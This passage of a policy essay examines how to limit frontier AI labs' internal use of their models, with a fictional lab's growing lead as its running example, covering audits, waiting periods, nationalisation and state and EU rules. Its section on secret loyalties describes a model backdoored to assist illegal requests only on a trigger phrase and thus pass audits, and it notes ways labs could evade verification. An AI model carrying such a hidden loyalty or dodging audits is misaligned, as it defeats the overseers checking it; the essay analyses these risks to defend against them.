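This compromise has two problems. The first is that Anthropic itself chose who got Mythos, and a company that decides which banks and agencies can defend themselves has considerable power over them. A regulator could choose the recipients instead. The second problem is that labs might also treat skill at AI research as a dangerous capability. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June, Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks from automated AI research as well as from cyberattacks and biological weapons.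 There are good reasons to test for this skill, but a lab that withheld it from customers for safety reasons would also deny its rivals what they need to keep up.

This problem had become more pressing by the end of the year. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better systems for detecting misuse. The employees and the company may well be right, but withholding the models leaves the labs' staff with better AI than anyone else, which Cotra's rule was meant to prevent.

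### Training models to obey the law

Cotra also proposes requiring labs to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Labs would need internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training a model to do something different. Again, a third party would verify this.

The rule would limit what Larkfield's leaders could do with their 18-month lead. A model that obeyed the law would refuse to hack a ministry, rig a market or hide a crime from auditors, even if the chief executive ordered it to. It would still help with a ruthless but legal lobbying campaign. The rule wouldn't change the lead itself, because it is legal to be far ahead and to use AI to get further ahead.

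It may also be unclear what the law requires. In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden argues that developers should decide in advance what an AI system does when the normal sources of authority disagree, and then train it to do that. Otherwise nobody can predict how it will behave in a constitutional crisis. Suppose a president orders a system to shut down a newspaper's website and a judge forbids it. A system trained to "obey the law" would have to work out which order to follow, and its developer might have given it no examples of such a conflict. Finnveden recommends listing many ambiguous cases and making labs or governments take a position on each.

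A legislature could write the positions into law, which would be better than leaving them to Larkfield. But a government that controlled the legislature could write them in its own favour, and the models would then follow them as faithfully as any other law.

### Looking for secret loyalties

A verifier must also check whether a model is as law-abiding as it appears. Forethought recommends auditing models for secret loyalties by examining the finished model, its training data and the code used to train it.

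The finished model, its training data and its code could each reveal something different to auditors. They can test the model by pretending to be the chief executive and asking for something illegal, but a model that helps only when the prompt contains a particular phrase will pass unless they guess the phrase. The training data might contain the examples that taught the model the phrase, and the code might show that someone added a step missing from the lab's records. A loyalty would be much harder to hide from all three checks than from one.

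The work grows quickly, though, once AI writes most of the code and data. Auditors would need AI to read it all, and if they used Larkfield's AI, it could share the loyalty they were trying to detect. They could use a rival's model while the rival was only six months behind, but that model might not be good enough once Larkfield was 18 normal months ahead.

Forethought therefore also wants to make secret loyalties harder to create. It recommends that AI systems doing research refuse to insert them, and that labs have security strong enough to stop even their own senior executives from doing so. For example, a lab could require two people from different departments to approve any change to the training code, and send a copy of each approval to an outside auditor. Finnveden similarly recommends controlling access to a model's trained parameters and reviewing the code that trains it. These controls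 work best if a lab adopts them while it still has enough human staff to notice when someone gets around them.

A government could impose such audits without new legislation by buying only audited models. But that would have no effect on a lab that didn't want government contracts. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic also shows that officials can use purchasing power for other ends. A law would reach more labs and be harder for one official to abuse.

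### Sharing with a few institutions instead of everyone

Forethought also recommends that labs share their capabilities with several independent stakeholders. This is narrower than Cotra's duty to sell, because Larkfield might have to give its model to the legislature's research staff, a government testing institute and a group of universities, but not to its rivals.

Larkfield's lead over its rival would still reach 18 normal months, but its executives would no longer be the only people with such good advice. Legislators could use the same model to look for traps in a bill Larkfield had helped to draft, and the testing institute would know how capable the model was. The risk of misuse would be far lower than with a public sale, although the model could leak from any of the new recipients.

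The recipients would have to be independent of Larkfield. If Larkfield could choose them, or cut them off after a critical report, they would have good reason to soften their criticism. Many public bodies also lack the chips and staff to make much use of a frontier model. A legislature that could run the model for only a few hours a day would be at a considerable disadvantage to a company running thousands of copies.

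Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections on the way to taking control. But it argues that some, such as government oversight, are harder to remove because no single company can end them.

### Government oversight, up to nationalisation

Finnveden's "obvious solution" to the risk of a company staging a coup is for the government and others to have significant oversight of the company's operations, up to nationalising frontier labs. He suggests setting out in advance which test results would show that AI had become powerful enough to need strong oversight, and what that oversight would involve.

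An American president probably couldn't take over a lab without Congress. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority. Congress could pass a law allowing a takeover, but the Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. At the price of its November share sale, buying Anthropic would cost about $1.5 trillion, roughly a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year.

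Nationalisation would solve the problem of access, since officials would own the models, chips and records. But Larkfield's lead would pass to whoever ran the new agency, and a government that wanted to misuse the models would no longer face a private owner who might have resisted. Forethought's report advises against centralising AI development in one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. The fictional Apex AI gained much of its influence through such a project.

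Finnveden's best suggestion for this problem is to give opposition parties and allied countries the right to audit AI, at least the AI that governments, armies and police use. An opposition party has an obvious motive to check whether the AI is loyal to the president, and might well be the last of the president's critics to lose its rights. It would need technical experts and security clearances, and the government would probably claim that some systems were too secret to show it. But the audits wouldn't depend on the people in charge policing themselves.

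### Amodei's plan

The most detailed proposal to limit internal use comes from the head of a lab. In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that labs had to improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law with five elements. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them as follows:

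| Element | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments | An assessment whenever a lab starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as at release |
| Testing and audits | Tests by the government or licensed third parties, with the power to block releases and internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators inside the labs, with access similar to an employee's |
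| Speed limit | A wait before a significantly more capable model can help to improve the next one |
| Pacing | No training or deployment beyond set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security |

The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, but he opposes a general pause because he thinks it is neither feasible nor desirable.

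Anthropic has voluntarily started to follow parts of the plan. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. It also delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Even so, a six-week delay puts Anthropic at a real disadvantage, because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

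Embedded evaluators would do the most to solve the problem of evidence. Amodei models them on bank supervisors, who work inside a bank and can see its records without an invitation. METR needed Anthropic's agreement to get access, whereas a supervisor would have it by law. But access isn't enough if nobody acts on what the evaluators find. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified problems but done too little to make the bank fix them.

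In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It would let labs pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. But a lab could still prefer evaluators known for finding few problems, so it would be safer for the government to assign evaluators and charge the lab.

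The draft would let the government block a model's use as well as its release, but only for dangers involving biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. Amodei's later plan could also stop training. Neither is mainly about a company's power. If Larkfield used its model to win control of an industry, or to write the advice ministers relied on, it wouldn't trigger any of the draft's three conditions.

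### What a waiting period would achieve

In the Larkfield example, a 60-day waiting period for both companies would delay Larkfield's lead without reducing it. Larkfield's researchers would get the model after two months. The rival would finish its own model after six months, but would then have to wait two months as well. Larkfield would therefore still have the speed-up to itself for six months, and its lead would still reach 18 normal months. Both companies and everyone trying to regulate them would reach that point two months later than without the rule.

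That extra time could be very useful because evaluators could study the model before it began changing its successors. But a rule meant to reduce the lead would have to treat the companies differently. If only the leader had to wait, the lead would peak at 14. If the rival could also buy the model and use it for research during the wait, the lead would shrink to two, because the rival would work at triple speed for two months while Larkfield worked at normal speed. A waiting period and a duty to sell would therefore be much more effective together than either alone.

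Critics mostly think the wait is too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. During the wait, researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had said in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but neither wait came close to producing a delay that long.

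These numbers depend on one group's assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up research, but the explanation for the short delay seems sound. A lab that trains new models more often loses less by using the previous one. A rule could instead require labs to use much older models, and the AI Futures Project has suggested a nine-month lag.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects more strongly and thinks the labs should stop altogether. He argues that the 14-day waits would total only 84 days even if AI needed six more generations to reach a dangerous level once it begins improving itself, an assumption he considers optimistic. Amodei replies that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting on its successor at once, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

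Anthropic also lets its new models do safety and security work during the wait. That is sensible, but the line between safety and capability research isn't clear. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research, and it also made them far more useful. A lab that wanted to evade the wait could describe much of its research as safety work.

Checking that a lab observes a waiting period would be difficult but probably not impossible. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post by annawang (2026), describes one method. Before using a version of a model, the lab would send an auditor that version's hash, a short code calculated from the exact trained parameters. Changing even one parameter would change the code. The lab could then use that version only for safety testing until the waiting period ended. In an emergency, such as an attack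 by another AI system, the auditor could approve early use of one named version.

A hash proves which version the lab registered, and when, without revealing the model itself, but the lab could still be running a version it never registered. To check, auditors would have to take samples from the lab's chips and compare the hashes, which again requires access to the data centres and job records. The same method would help audits for secret loyalties, because it could show whether the model in use was the one the auditors had examined.

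Many of the other tools don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a proposed federal framework relies on evaluation methods, measures of AI self-improvement and certified assessors that are still missing, and expects them to take several years to develop. If so, Congress could pass Amodei's law before anyone is qualified to enforce it. Starting with embedded evaluators might help, since they could learn how the labs work while others developed the tests.

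David Sacks again calls the plan "regulatory capture", because large labs can absorb the fixed costs and start-ups can't. He also argues that it wouldn't suit the many small custom models that businesses use. As Parekh describes it, though, the plan wouldn't cover most of those models or their developers. A start-up would bear the costs only once it approached the frontier, when it would probably have billions of dollars. They would still make it more expensive to challenge the leaders.

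### California's attempt to write a waiting period into law

In December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would make the waiting period law. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill as applying to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. From April 2027, these developers would have to wait after last changing a new frontier model's parameters before using it for their own AI research. The bill leaves the length of the wait blank for now. It would also cap the share of compute that goes to research.

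During the wait, the lab could still sell the model. This might give customers a head start over the lab's own researchers, as in the example where Larkfield's lead shrank to two months. Lifland and colleagues warn that a start-up could use the model to do the lab's research for it and then hand over the results.

They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they consider another gap more serious. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so a lab could do its research with a smaller new model, which might be better than the large, older models the bill would allow it to use.

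The bill also doesn't require independent checks of a company's compute reports until October 2028, 18 months after the limits begin, and the regulator couldn't carry out audits itself before then. Only the attorney general could enforce the law. At Larkfield's speed, a company could make four and a half years of normal progress in those 18 months.

### What the law requires now

Existing rules do reach internal deployment, but mostly by making labs write about it:

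| Rule | What it requires for internal use | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published plan for managing catastrophic risk, including from internal use, and regular summaries to the state | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Risk assessment during development, but mainly for models that a company puts on the market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
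| White House Accord | Internal safety teams, outside auditors and board oversight | None |

California's law comes closest to addressing the problem directly. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. They must also report serious safety incidents, and they can't punish certain employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI regulation elsewhere.

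Suppose Larkfield sends its first summary three months after its researchers start using the model. By then its lead has doubled to 12 normal months. Officials can read the summary but have no power to stop Larkfield from using the model. The maximum fine for a violation would also hardly matter to a lab that spends billions of dollars on compute.

The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, though the largest may have used more. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. As with Anthropic's draft bill, a gradual increase in a company's power doesn't count as a catastrophe.

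New York's original bill would have barred labs from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's changes removed this ban. The final law follows California's closely. It gives labs 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and sets up an office in New York's financial regulator to oversee the labs.

The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, a threshold that covers many more models than California's. Companies that signed the code of practice have also agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life. But the Act's main duties depend on a company putting a model on the European market. Its preamble makes an exception for models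 used only for internal processes, if these aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. Larkfield could argue that a model it kept for research in California met that description. The Commission might disagree, but its inspectors would have few ways to find out what the model was doing.

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. In early December, the president's AI task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will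 hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set January dates for board reviews.

The auditors are to monitor the safety of the companies' models, which could include unreleased ones. The Accord would then reach further than the EU's rules. It has also moved faster than legislation in Congress, and already has dates and named tasks. However, Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. Each company also hires its own auditor, and the auditors will start work a month before the standards are due. Larkfield could sign the Accord, pass its audit and still build up its full 18-month lead, because none of the commitments limits how it uses a safe model.

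Congress could strengthen these rules or remove some of them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft would suspend state laws for three years, judging by the title of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. If Congress overrides California's law without a replacement that covers internal use, labs will no longer have to tell any American government how they manage the risks of models they keep to themselves.
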